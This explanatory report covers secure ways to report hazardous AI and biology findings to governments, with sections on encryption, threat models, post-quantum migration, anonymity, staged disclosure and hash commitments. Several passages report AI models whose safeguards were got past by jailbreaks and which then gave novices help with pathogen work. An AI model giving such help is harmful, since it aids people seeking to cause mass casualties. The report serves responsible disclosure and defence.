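# Secure channels for reporting hazardous research: what counts as secure and who verifies it

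## The problem: telling authorities about a dangerous finding

A secure reporting channel lets someone who has discovered something dangerous tell a government about it without also telling people who would misuse it. Software engineers have run such channels for software flaws since the late 1980s, and governments have long had systems for protecting their own secrets. Dangerous results in biology and AI often fit neither system. The people who have them tend to work in universities, companies and small non-profits, without access to the networks that carry official secrets. A quick patch often can't make the results harmless, either.

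Suppose four researchers at a small non-profit, none with a security clearance, test an AI model that anyone can buy access to. They give people with no laboratory training a series of tasks from the planning of a dangerous biological procedure. Half may use the model and half may use only a search engine, and the half with the model does far better. The researchers now have the scores, the prompts and several hundred pages of transcripts, some of which read like instructions. They want to tell their government today, but they need to know what they may send, to whom and by what means, and how they can tell whether that means is safe.

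Such a result is plausible. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Of the participants with access, 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. However, all of the work was done on a computer, and participants with and without access scored about the same on one virology design task for which they received the key scientific paper. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, some laboratory research has found that chatbots teach novices certain skills but don't help much across the range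 of tasks needed to make a virus. A team with a result like the 2026 study's has evidence of a risk but cannot say how large it is, which is one reason to want a government, with its own specialists, to look at it.

### Four obstacles on the first day

The team's earlier promises partly determine what it may send. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot before release, told the newspaper that the chatbot had explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in a transit system. He asked the reporters to leave out the pathogen's name. He declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Another scientist in the same story spoke only anonymously because he feared professional reprisal. A channel can protect the biology, the product's name or the person's identity while exposing one of the others.

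Anyone reporting a dangerous finding must also decide how much detail to include. The companies whose chatbots appear in The Star replied that the conversations did not contain enough to let anyone cause harm, and Google's biologists judged that the material from its model was already public. An official could hardly settle that dispute without reading the transcripts. So the details an official needs to check a report are also the ones a thief would most want. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement*, gave the US Senate only a "high-level summary of what can be shared publicly". His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had asked leading models several dozen questions about making and using biological weapons, each at least ten times, and found that the models answered almost all of them accurately at least some of the time. Senators could learn from the summary that there was a problem, but they could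 not check any of the answers.

Finding the right official to read the report may be even harder. By the end of the Biden administration, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that cuts and reorganisations then shrank the group, and that, according to three former officials, at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. A White House official told the New York Times that some staff on the National Security Council and in several agencies were focused on biodefence, so the right official may well exist, but an outside team has little way of knowing who it is.

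The US government's arrangements for AI results mostly serve the companies that build the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US standards agency NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 adds a voluntary review in which developers can give the government early access to a model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) lists the confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections that apply to this access. Whether a model falls under the order depends on its cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the order was not written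 for four outsiders with a biological result.

People have so far relied heavily on reporting such findings in person. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, followed ChatGPT's directions for obtaining the ingredients of a pathogen, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and had a colleague take the box to a White House meeting. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes what appears to be the same visit and says Casagrande carried the box. States Newsroom reports that CivAI, a small non-profit, keeps its demonstration of AI help with a biological threat from the public so as not to inspire anyone. Pluribus News lists NIST staff, state lawmakers and police among the audiences for CivAI's presentations. A face-to-face meeting leaves nothing on a network for an eavesdropper to copy, but it requires an invitation, which an unknown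 team is unlikely to get on the day it asks, and the visitors cannot control what notes their hosts take.

### The basic terms

A *hazardous finding* is a research result whose details could help someone cause serious harm. The harm comes when the result spreads. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk created by the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because possible spread counts, a file of transcripts in an official's inbox is a hazard even before anyone leaks it.

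Bostrom also separates several forms of hazardous information. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous, and so can a general idea without details, since a capable reader may work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent possibility among things already known, which saves an adversary the search. The team's transcripts may be hazardous data. Its main finding, that a certain model helps novices with a certain task, is at least an attention hazard, and deleting the transcripts would not remove it. Secrecy carries a risk too, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

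*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system for AI, notes that US regulations use *dual-use* for goods with both commercial and military applications, while other writers use it for technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. The broader meaning is more useful for hazardous findings, many of which have no military application. For example, Stanford researchers used an AI model called Evo to design a virus that kills harmful bacteria, but the model could also design new toxins, according to a scientist who works with it.

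The same proposal has terms for most of the roles involved. The *finder*, who has the finding and may report it, can be an independent researcher, a contractor, a government tester or the developer itself. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a case of the last kind, in which Anthropic's developers judged the cyber potential of their model Mythos 5 hazardous enough to slow its release. The *recipient* is the authority or other body the finder reports to. A *coordinator* takes in reports, sorts them and passes them to those who can act, whom the proposal calls *defenders*. A defender could be a health agency, or a company that makes DNA to order and can screen those orders.

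The *channel* is the report's whole path, from the finder's device, through the transmission, to the recipient's systems and the people who read the report there. Most discussion of secure channels covers only the transmission, although the report is readable at both ends and may stay with the recipient for years.

### Reporting, publishing, incident reports and whistleblowing

Telling an authority about a finding is easy to confuse with three other acts, each of which needs a different kind of protection.

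A *report to an authority* goes to a few people so that they can act before others learn of the danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* explains that defenders have time to respond only if malicious actors do not yet know about a capability, or know about it but cannot get a system that has it. In the opening scenario, the model is already on sale, so malicious actors can get it, and the time defenders have depends on how few people know what the four researchers know.

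Publication gives the finding to everyone at once, including people who can criticise it, repeat it or build defences that no official would have thought of. Zhang and colleagues published, acknowledging that their paper creates an attention hazard but arguing that hiding the evidence would leave people who design safeguards uninformed. They printed aggregate results and left out operational detail. This compromise is not always possible. In the 2011 and 2012 dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, the disputed details were methods that other scientists wanted to read.

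An *incident report* concerns something that has already happened. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes incident reporting as formal notice of a defined event, generally required by a law or an agreement. Under the brief's terms, a developer that tells an agency about early results from its own testing is sharing information. The distinction matters because companies will share less if a voluntary briefing can trigger a legal duty to report. By contrast, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single national hub for reports of both harms that have occurred and hazards that might lead to harm, including dangerous capabilities. The hub would give analysts a fuller picture, but it would keep hazardous findings in the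 same system as a large number of ordinary complaints.

*Whistleblowing* is a disclosure about misconduct, usually by someone inside the organisation at fault. The content may be harmless to the public but ruinous to the sender. The sender most needs protection from an employer, so Croxton and colleagues ask for a ban on retaliation and for the option of revealing one's name only to the hub's staff. The finder of a dangerous capability, by contrast, may not be accusing anyone.

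A single event can fall into several of these categories within days. In April 2026 researchers from a counterterrorism centre of the Department of Homeland Security reported to an authority by showing members of Congress, behind closed doors, what AI models will produce once someone has disabled their safeguards. The House Committee on Homeland Security publicised the session the same week in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards then logged it as *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026), although the demonstration had harmed no one.

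The opening scenario would fall under all four headings if one of the transcripts came from a real customer who had tried the procedure, and if an employee of the developer had told the team that managers knew of the danger and broke the company's own safety policy to release the model on time. The researchers would then have a finding to report, an incident to notify, a source who is a whistleblower and, eventually, a paper to write. If they put everything into one email, the people investigating the company's conduct would receive biological instructions they don't need, and the biologists would receive the name of a source who could lose their job as a result. Keeping the four acts separate lets the team send each recipient only what that recipient needs.

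### What "secure" and "verified" leave out

Four ideas recur in any discussion of how to protect such a report.

*Encryption* scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects the message in transit, but not after the recipient opens it on a device that somebody else controls.

*Classification* is a government's decision, under its own rules, to mark information as secret at a certain level. Everyone who holds the information must then store, send and discuss it only in approved ways.

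A *clearance* is a government's decision that a person or site may hold classified information up to a certain level. In the United States, people cannot apply for one on their own, because a government agency or a cleared employer has to sponsor them.

*Need to know* is the rule that people get information only if a task requires it, whatever their clearance. Even an official with the highest clearance should not see the team's report unless they have a part in handling it.

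None of the four makes a channel secure in every case. An encrypted messaging app may keep the transcripts from a criminal who watches the network but not from an intelligence service that has broken into the official's phone. How long the channel must stay secure also varies. Nearly three years after the White House demonstration, New York Times reporters used a standard trick to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, and the chatbot discussed details of the same virus. Keeping that finding secret until the developers fixed the problem would have required a channel that stayed secure for at least that long. An AI result can also be split into parts that need different levels of protection, since the overall score may need none while the prompts need a great deal.

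So a definition of "secure" has to specify which parts of the report the channel protects, against whom and for how long.

Asking who verifies a channel also means asking on whose behalf they checked it. An agency's security staff may examine its mail system carefully and advise the head of the agency that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have then verified the system for the agency, which is concerned about its own secrets and liability. The four researchers are worried about their source, their contract and what a stranger might do with page 212 of the transcripts. The assessment was not done for them, and they will probably never see it.

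## What makes a channel secure

Security engineers break security down into separate properties. Six of these matter to the four researchers, and a channel that has only five of them can still fail.

### Six properties

*Confidentiality* means that only the intended readers can read the report. Suppose the team posts the transcripts on a busy public message board, under a pseudonym agreed with an official, and adds a digital signature, a code that only the team can produce and that the official can check. The transcripts aren't confidential, because any visitor to the board can read them. But the official knows who wrote the file and that nobody has altered it, and an observer can't tell which of the board's thousands of visitors it was meant for.

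*Integrity* means that nobody can change the report in transit without the recipient noticing. Encryption alone does not guarantee this. With some older methods, an attacker who cannot read a message can still flip chosen bits in it, and if they know where a number appears, they can change an accuracy of 17% to 97%. Modern encryption software adds a check value that lets the recipient detect such changes.

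*Authentication* means that each side can establish who the other is. If an agency's web form accepts reports from anyone, they may arrive private and intact, but the official who opens one cannot tell whether it came from four researchers or from someone who invented the transcripts to damage a competitor. Mistaking someone else for the agency does more harm, because a team that uploads its file to a convincing imitation of the agency's site gives the transcripts to whoever built it.

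*Availability* means that the channel works when the finder needs it, and *speed* is how soon the report reaches someone who can act. A trusted courier with an encrypted drive may meet every other requirement but fail these two. If the receiving office takes drives only by appointment and the next appointment is three weeks away, the model stays on sale until then while nobody in government knows about the problem.

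*Concealment of metadata* means hiding the facts about a message other than its content, such as who wrote to whom, and when. Encrypted email does this poorly, because mail servers need the addresses to deliver the message, and many systems leave the subject line unencrypted too. If a group known for testing AI models sends several hundred pages to a biodefence office, an observer can guess that the group has found something, and in which field. That guess is an attention hazard, and the observer also knows whose laptops to break into for the details.

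*Protection of the endpoints* covers the devices and accounts where the report is readable. An end-to-end encrypted messenger encrypts each message on the sender's phone and decrypts it on the recipient's, so the company running the service cannot read it, but spyware on either phone can.

Strengthening one property can weaken another. A signature that proves the author's identity to the official also proves it to anyone who steals the file. An agency that keeps backup copies so that the report is always available also creates more places from which it can be stolen.

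### One encrypted submission, step by step

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. The recipient publishes the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the private key, which is the only key that can decrypt it. Programs that follow OpenPGP, a common standard for encrypting email and files, combine this with a faster method that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.

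1. The team gets the recipient's public key, say from the agency's website. An eavesdropper on the team's network sees that someone there visited the site, and when. If an impostor has planted a false key, he can open whatever the team encrypts with it, provided that he can also intercept the file. He can then encrypt the file again with the agency's real key and pass it on, and neither side will notice. The team therefore has to check by a separate route that the key belongs to the recipient.

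2. The team's software creates a random session key, a long number for this one file, and encrypts the file with it. All of this happens on the laptop, so an eavesdropper on the network sees nothing, and a false public key does no harm yet. A compromised laptop ruins everything at this point, because malware can copy the transcripts before the software encrypts them.

3. The software encrypts the session key with the recipient's public key and attaches the result to the file. If the public key is false, the impostor can now unlock the session key and the agency cannot. OpenPGP programs normally mark the outside of the package with an identifier of the recipient's key, so anyone who obtains the package can look up who is able to open it.

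4. The team signs. Its software computes a short fingerprint of the file and processes it with the team's own private key, and a change of a single character would make the fingerprint fail to match. OpenPGP programs usually do this before they encrypt, which locks the signature inside the package and hides the signer from eavesdroppers. Someone who has stolen the team's private key can sign forged reports in its name. The signature does not expose the impostor with the false public key, because he can forward the signed file without changing it.

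5. The team sends the package by email. An eavesdropper on the mail's route may see both addresses, the time and the approximate size.

6. The recipient's software uses the private key to unlock the session key, opens the file with it and checks the signature. The network shows nothing new. An attacker who controls the official's computer reads the transcripts when the official does. If he copies the private key, he can also open every earlier package for that key that he has recorded. Messengers such as Signal limit this damage by changing keys constantly and deleting the old ones.

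The package consists of E_K(M), the signed file M encrypted under the session key K, and E_P(K), the session key encrypted under the recipient's public key P. An attacker needs to break only one of the two to read the file. If he can recover K from E_P(K), he can decrypt the file no matter how strong its encryption is.

### Five ways to deliver the same report

The team could send its transcripts by any of five common routes.

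| Channel | Where the report is readable | What an observer may learn | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted email | Both computers, but not the mail servers between them | Both addresses, time, size, often the subject line | Seconds to minutes |
| Web portal over TLS | The finder's computer, the agency's server and any staff account with access | That someone at the finder's address contacted the agency, and roughly how much they sent | Seconds to minutes |
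| End-to-end encrypted messenger | Every device in the conversation, including linked computers | That both parties use the service, and sometimes when | Seconds |
| Hand delivery of an encrypted drive | The computers that write and read the drive | That someone visited the building | Hours or days |
| Meeting in a secured room | The paper on the table, the notes and the memories of those present | Names in calendars and visitor logs | Days or weeks |

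The web portal is the easiest channel for a stranger to use and the easiest to misjudge. TLS, the protocol behind the lock symbol in a browser, encrypts the connection between the browser and the server. According to the standard US government banner on NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* page, the lock means visitors have "safely connected". That is a fair description of the connection, but the server decrypts the file on arrival, and the file's safety then depends on how the agency stores it and who can log in. If a team encrypts the file with an official's public key before uploading it, the file stays encrypted on the server and the team keeps the convenience of the portal.

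Hand delivery and meetings both keep the report off the network. At a meeting, leaving phones outside the room also removes the most likely listening devices, and the team can take its paper home afterward. But an official who has only heard the transcripts read aloud will struggle to have a specialist check them the next day. For a first contact, the team would probably do better to send a short message without technical detail through the portal, then follow up with a meeting or an encrypted file, than to rely on any one channel.

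### Signal and TeleMessage in 2025

Two cases involving senior US officials in 2025 show how a messenger can expose secrets even when its encryption holds. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal on his personal phone to tell a group about upcoming strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, and the group included a journalist who had been added by accident. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth had sent the number of aircraft and their strike times over an "unapproved, unsecure network" two to four hours before the operation. Some of the details matched material that US Central Command had marked secret and closed to foreign nationals, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Signalgate’ report lands today, intensifying fight over Hegseth’s messaging*.

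Hegseth said he had shared only general details that were unclassified or could be safely declassified by him. The inspector general agreed that Hegseth had the authority to declassify. But Hegseth had still broken a Pentagon instruction that, as Lawfare notes, bars using personal devices for official business and unapproved messaging apps for nonpublic information. So the dispute over classification did not settle whether the channel was acceptable.

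The journalist was a member of the Signal group, so the app delivered these messages without anyone having to break its encryption. Encryption cannot correct a mistake in the list of participants. States Newsroom reports that an official told investigators Hegseth had posted the same operational information in a second chat called "Defense Team Huddle". Each additional group adds phones on which someone can read the plans.

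In the other case, an Israeli company, TeleMessage, sold a modified version of Signal that archived users' messages for their employers. The company's documentation described end-to-end encryption from the phone to the archive. But the archiving system held readable copies, and attackers exploited this in May 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-47729* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*, by the security researcher Micah Lee, reported that the hacker had not obtained the messages of cabinet members or of Mike Waltz, President Trump's national security adviser until that month. The hacker did get other users' archived chats, and data related to Customs and Border Protection and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

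TechRadar's *Signal clone used by federal agencies hit in attacks targeting major flaws* reports that hackers took the chats and metadata of 60 government officials. According to SC Media, the stolen material included senders, recipients, group names and timestamps, and SecurityWeek mentions a list of hundreds of customs employees. Such a list is useful to an attacker even if every message on the server is trivial.

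The modified app had an extra endpoint that its users could not see. Agencies often have a legal duty to keep official messages, so removing archives altogether is unrealistic. If an official proposes a messenger, the four researchers should therefore ask which app it is, whether anything copies the messages elsewhere, and who else is in the conversation.

### Three adversaries and one portal

A *threat model* is a description of the adversaries a channel must withstand and what they can do. A government portal, for example, might use ordinary TLS, store reports on its server in readable form and have staff log in with passwords.

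A curious outsider, such as a hobbyist on the same café Wi-Fi as the researchers, can watch traffic but will not break into anything. The portal is secure against this outsider, who sees only a connection to the agency and a stream of encrypted data.

A criminal group wants something to sell or use for extortion. It is unlikely to attack the encryption when it can email the team a link to a fake portal, guess a staff member's password or exploit an old flaw in the server's software. The portal is secure against such a group only if the agency fixes these flaws quickly and requires more than a password to log in. Lee describes the TeleMessage hacker's access to archived chats as trivial, which suggests how little effort such an attack can take.

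A foreign intelligence service can do all of this and more. It can record traffic where large cables pass through its territory, use phone flaws that nobody else knows about, recruit a member of the agency's staff and wait for years. It may also know of unpublished attacks on encryption. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* in December 2026, after US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. Mozilla's working assumption is that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system, which would endanger a small number of high-value targets. If the portal relies on that system, it may fail against an intelligence service even though nobody has broken into the server, while still keeping reports secret from the hobbyist in the café.

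The team does not always need to plan for the strongest adversary. The model in its study is commercially available, so a foreign intelligence service could buy access and run similar tests, and stealing the transcripts would mostly save it time. Criminals and individuals without laboratory training would gain more from the prompts. A strong adversary has more to gain when the finding concerns an unreleased model or a biological method that few laboratories could work out, because stealing the report may be the only way to get the information.

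### Recording now and decrypting later

An adversary who cannot decrypt a message today can store it until he can, a tactic security specialists call *harvest now, decrypt later*. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) stated in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Replacing the encryption later does not protect messages already recorded. A report is therefore at risk if its contents will stay dangerous for longer than its encryption will hold. A method for making a pathogen resist treatment, for example, may still be dangerous in twenty years.

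The main long-term worry is a large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. No known machine can yet break the encryption in use this way. NIST mathematician Regenscheid (2026) explains that such computers threaten public-key methods such as RSA and Diffie-Hellman but have much less effect on methods in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The weak part of the team's package is therefore E_P(K). NIST considers approved single-key methods with at least 128 bits of security good enough to keep, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

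In August 2024, NIST published three standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist attacks by both classical and quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. Another signature standard is in development, and in March 2025 NIST selected a further method, HQC, for standardisation.

Adopting post-quantum cryptography will take years. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum, and the executive order behind it require the most important and sensitive federal systems to change how they establish keys by the end of 2030 and how they create digital signatures by the end of 2031. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will discourage the older public-key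 methods after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035. Earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

The December 2026 announcement cast doubt on that timetable. The NSA and two other US bodies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. They did not name the systems, but said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods used across the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. On his reading, ordinary computers might be enough for the attack.

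The evidence for this is indirect. The NSA did not describe any method as broken, and Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* points out that the agency had left the curve P-256 off its approved list in 2015 without anyone confirming an attack. That history does not explain why a second curve-based method appeared among those the NSA now wanted operators to find and remove. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites the security specialist Bruce Schneier, among others, for a similar conclusion, which he drew from a source he considered reliable. It also reports that the former NSA official Rob Joyce thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

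The episode is also an example of companies reporting hazardous findings to a government in confidence. The agencies withheld the details, but the list of methods they advised removing gave outside experts a good idea of where to look. A recipient that keeps a report secret can still reveal part of it by issuing urgent advice.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum method for attacking structured lattices, the type of mathematical problem that the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on. A review group of 21 cryptographers concluded that, at the sizes people use, the method would need more computing power than known attacks. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST remained confident in its standards and promised an earlier end date for the old methods, but had not yet set one. The review group recommended combining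 methods that rely on different mathematics, so that a breakthrough against one would not expose the message.

Whether researchers can upload a file with post-quantum protection depends largely on the agency's server. Firefox has supported post-quantum key establishment since 2024, but Mozilla found that it protected only 52% of the browser's connections, partly because many servers did not support it. Post-quantum signatures are even less common. In a test of 40 well-known websites described by Xataka, 37 offered post-quantum encryption and none used post-quantum signatures. An attacker who can forge signatures could impersonate the agency's portal while researchers are connecting to it, but could not use the forgeries to decrypt previously recorded connections.

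The team can avoid the vulnerable step if it can meet the official once. It can hand over a long random key on paper and later encrypt its files with that key alone. A recording of those files would then contain no session key encrypted with a public-key method, so a future quantum computer would be of little help in decrypting them.

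## Identity, anonymity and disclosure in stages

A finder can hand an official a cryptographic key on paper only once they have met. The first message usually goes out before then, when the finder has only an address from a website and the official has only an email from a stranger. Each has to work out who the other is, but a finder who fears reprisals may not want to be identified.

### Confirming that a key belongs to the authority

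Many organisations publish contact details for security reports in a text file called security.txt, at a fixed place on their website. Foudil and Shafranovich defined its format in *RFC 9116* for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. The file must have a Contact field and an Expires field, which gives the date after which nobody should rely on the file. An optional Encryption field links to the organisation's public key, and an optional Canonical field lists the addresses where the genuine file is located. *RFC 9116* recommends that organisations sign the file and set it to expire within a year.

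OpenAI's files show why these fields matter. A copy from April 2025 gives a reporting page, an email address, a link to a key and a canonical address. An older copy on OpenAI's content server expired in January 2024, and its Canonical field does not list the address where it is hosted. Either problem is reason enough to disregard the older copy, even though it is signed.

An attacker who controls the website can replace the file, the key and the signature together, so a current file in the right place can still contain a false key. Foudil and Shafranovich leave researchers to find a secure way to check the key.

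The usual way to check a key is to compare fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the key, 40 characters long in the RFC's example. The team computes the fingerprint of the key it has downloaded, phones the agency on a number from an independent source, such as a printed directory, and asks the office to read out its own. If all 40 characters match, an impostor would have had to corrupt both the website and the phone call to fool the team. Comparing only the last few characters is not enough, because an attacker can generate keys until one shares them. A finder who doesn't want to phone can look for the same fingerprint in an archived copy of the website from a year ago, which would expose a recent substitution but not an old one.

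Even a genuine security.txt file may lead to the wrong office. Organisations use these files to receive reports of flaws in their own websites and products, so a health agency's file probably leads to the people who maintain its servers. They can confirm a key and suggest a colleague to contact, but they shouldn't receive biological transcripts.

### How an official can judge a stranger

A published address attracts spam and automated reports, and a report may contain malicious code, so an official has good reason not to open several hundred pages from an unknown sender. If the sender gives a name and an employer, the official can call back through the employer's switchboard, look up the sender's earlier work and ask colleagues in the field. These checks establish who sent the report but not whether its claims are correct, even when the sender is a well-known scientist.

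The official can also test the claim itself. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that an alleged *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and partners including Amazon. By its account, many less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an official with the report and access to the models could repeat the comparison.

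Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Assessors score how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort a working attack requires and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. If the technique adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. Assessors can judge most of this without knowing who sent the report. However, a technique can score zero on the last criterion if a "trusted reporter" is keeping it confidential, and an official cannot describe an unknown reporter that way.

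### Anonymity against authentication

Anonymity hides who sent a report, whereas confidentiality hides what it contains. A team that sends an encrypted file under its members' names has confidentiality without anonymity. A finder can give their name to one official who promises not to share it, but that protection depends on the official's discretion and the security of the agency's records.

Anonymity and authentication conflict for the following reasons:

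1. Finders may suffer if others learn who they are. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. An employee who reports a finding may lose their job.
2. Acting on a report can be costly for other people. Fable 5's users lost access to it over a disputed finding, and a competitor could try to cause the same damage with an invented one.
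3. An official therefore needs grounds to believe a report before acting. A name provides some quickly, since the official can check the finder's record and ask questions, and the finder has a reputation to lose.
4. Without a name, the official has to rely more on the contents, which may mean asking for the prompts and transcripts. The finder must then send the most dangerous material before knowing whether the recipient will protect it.

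A name helps more when the claim is harder to check. An official with access to the model can type in a jailbreak and see whether it works. The four researchers' comparison of novices is much harder to check. Anyone could forge their transcripts, and even genuine ones would show only what the model wrote, not whether the participants were novices or the two groups were comparable. So the four have more need to give their names than someone reporting a jailbreak does.

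Several arrangements reduce the conflict. One is a *pseudonymous inbox*, an account that a finder keeps using under an invented name. The official can ask questions and record whether the answers prove reliable. The European AI Office's whistleblower tool allows this kind of anonymous follow-up. But a new pseudonym has no track record, and a single login from the finder's office network may reveal who they are.

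SecureDrop, an open-source system that newsrooms run for anonymous sources, gives stronger protection. The source connects through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay knows both the source and the destination. The site gives the source a random codename for collecting replies, and staff open the files on a computer that never goes online. An authority could run a similar system, but it could not hide identifying clues in the documents. If an official sends prompts from a report to the AI developer for an explanation, the developer may be able to search its logs and find the account that entered them.

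A lawyer can tell an official that a client exists and holds a certain post without naming the client, and in many countries professional secrecy protects that relationship, with exceptions. Few lawyers could judge whether the biology is correct, though, and their office becomes another place from which someone could steal the report. A technical body can assess a finding better. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has received reports of software flaws since 1988 and passed them to the affected companies. To vouch for a report, such a body must read enough of it to stake its reputation on it, and even a good reputation may not secure a fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables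 for fixes and do not guarantee action.

### Sending the report in stages

The two sides can build trust in steps, so that the dangerous details go last.

The finder first sends an unclassified notice that a finding exists, containing nothing that would do much harm if a newspaper published it. The four researchers could write that a commercially available AI model appears to help untrained people with a hazardous biological task, that their evidence comes from a controlled comparison, and that they need a contact who can receive sensitive files. They would not identify the model or the task, or include the prompts.

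If an official replies, the two sides agree on a channel. They confirm each other's keys and decide who will read the material, where the agency will store it and whether any law could require the agency to release it. They may also find that the official doesn't need all of the material.

Then the team sends the details in stages. It might start with a description of the method and the scores, followed by a handful of prompts for a government specialist to try. It needs to send the full transcripts only if questions remain. If the team loses confidence in the recipient partway through, it can stop before exposing the rest.

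Similarly, when Anthropic reports software flaws, it contacts a project before sending a large volume of findings. But a cautious notice is easy to mistake for spam, and the model remains on sale while the team waits for an answer. The team should therefore decide in advance when to try another recipient.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked across many harmful topics, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If he had first sent a short notice, he might have learned that nobody was answering before he sent the screenshots, but a short notice would have been even easier to ignore.

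### Committing to a document without revealing it

A finder may later want to prove what a report contained at the time of the first message. A *cryptographic commitment* makes this possible using a *hash function*, the calculation that produces a file's short fingerprint in a digital signature.

1. The team finishes its report M and generates a long random number r.
2. It joins the two and computes the hash h = H(r ‖ M), where H is a hash function such as SHA-3 and ‖ means "followed by".
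3. It publishes h where other people can record it, and keeps r and M secret.
4. Months later it gives r and M to an official, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with h.

Recovering an unknown input from h, a 224-bit SHA-3 hash, would take about 2²²⁴ attempts by the best general method. Finding two different inputs with the same hash, which would let the team swap one report for another, would take about 2¹¹². Both are far from feasible. Without the random number, someone who suspected that M was a one-line statement about a particular model could hash every likely sentence and look for a match.

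A match proves that this exact document existed by the time others recorded h, but not that the document is true or who wrote it. A dishonest finder could publish hashes of fifty contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Including a hash therefore doesn't make the four researchers' notice more credible on the day it arrives. The hash lets the official check later that the team didn't alter its results after talking to the agency or the developer. If the team commits separately to the scores, prompts and transcripts, it can reveal the scores and keep the rest secret.

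Anthropic used commitments on a large scale in April 2026, when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's new model had found thousands of serious software flaws. They could describe very few of the flaws because more than 99% were still unpatched. They published 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and working attacks, and promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the affected party. They acknowledged that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". The labels beside the hashes still created a small attention hazard, since one referred to a way past a smartphone's lock screen.

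By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 hashes of documents describing software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry at first shows only the hash and a date. The company adds severity ratings after it has notified the software's maintainers, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that anyone can then download the document and recompute the hash. The document includes the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the original severity ratings, so readers can see whether anyone changed a rating later.

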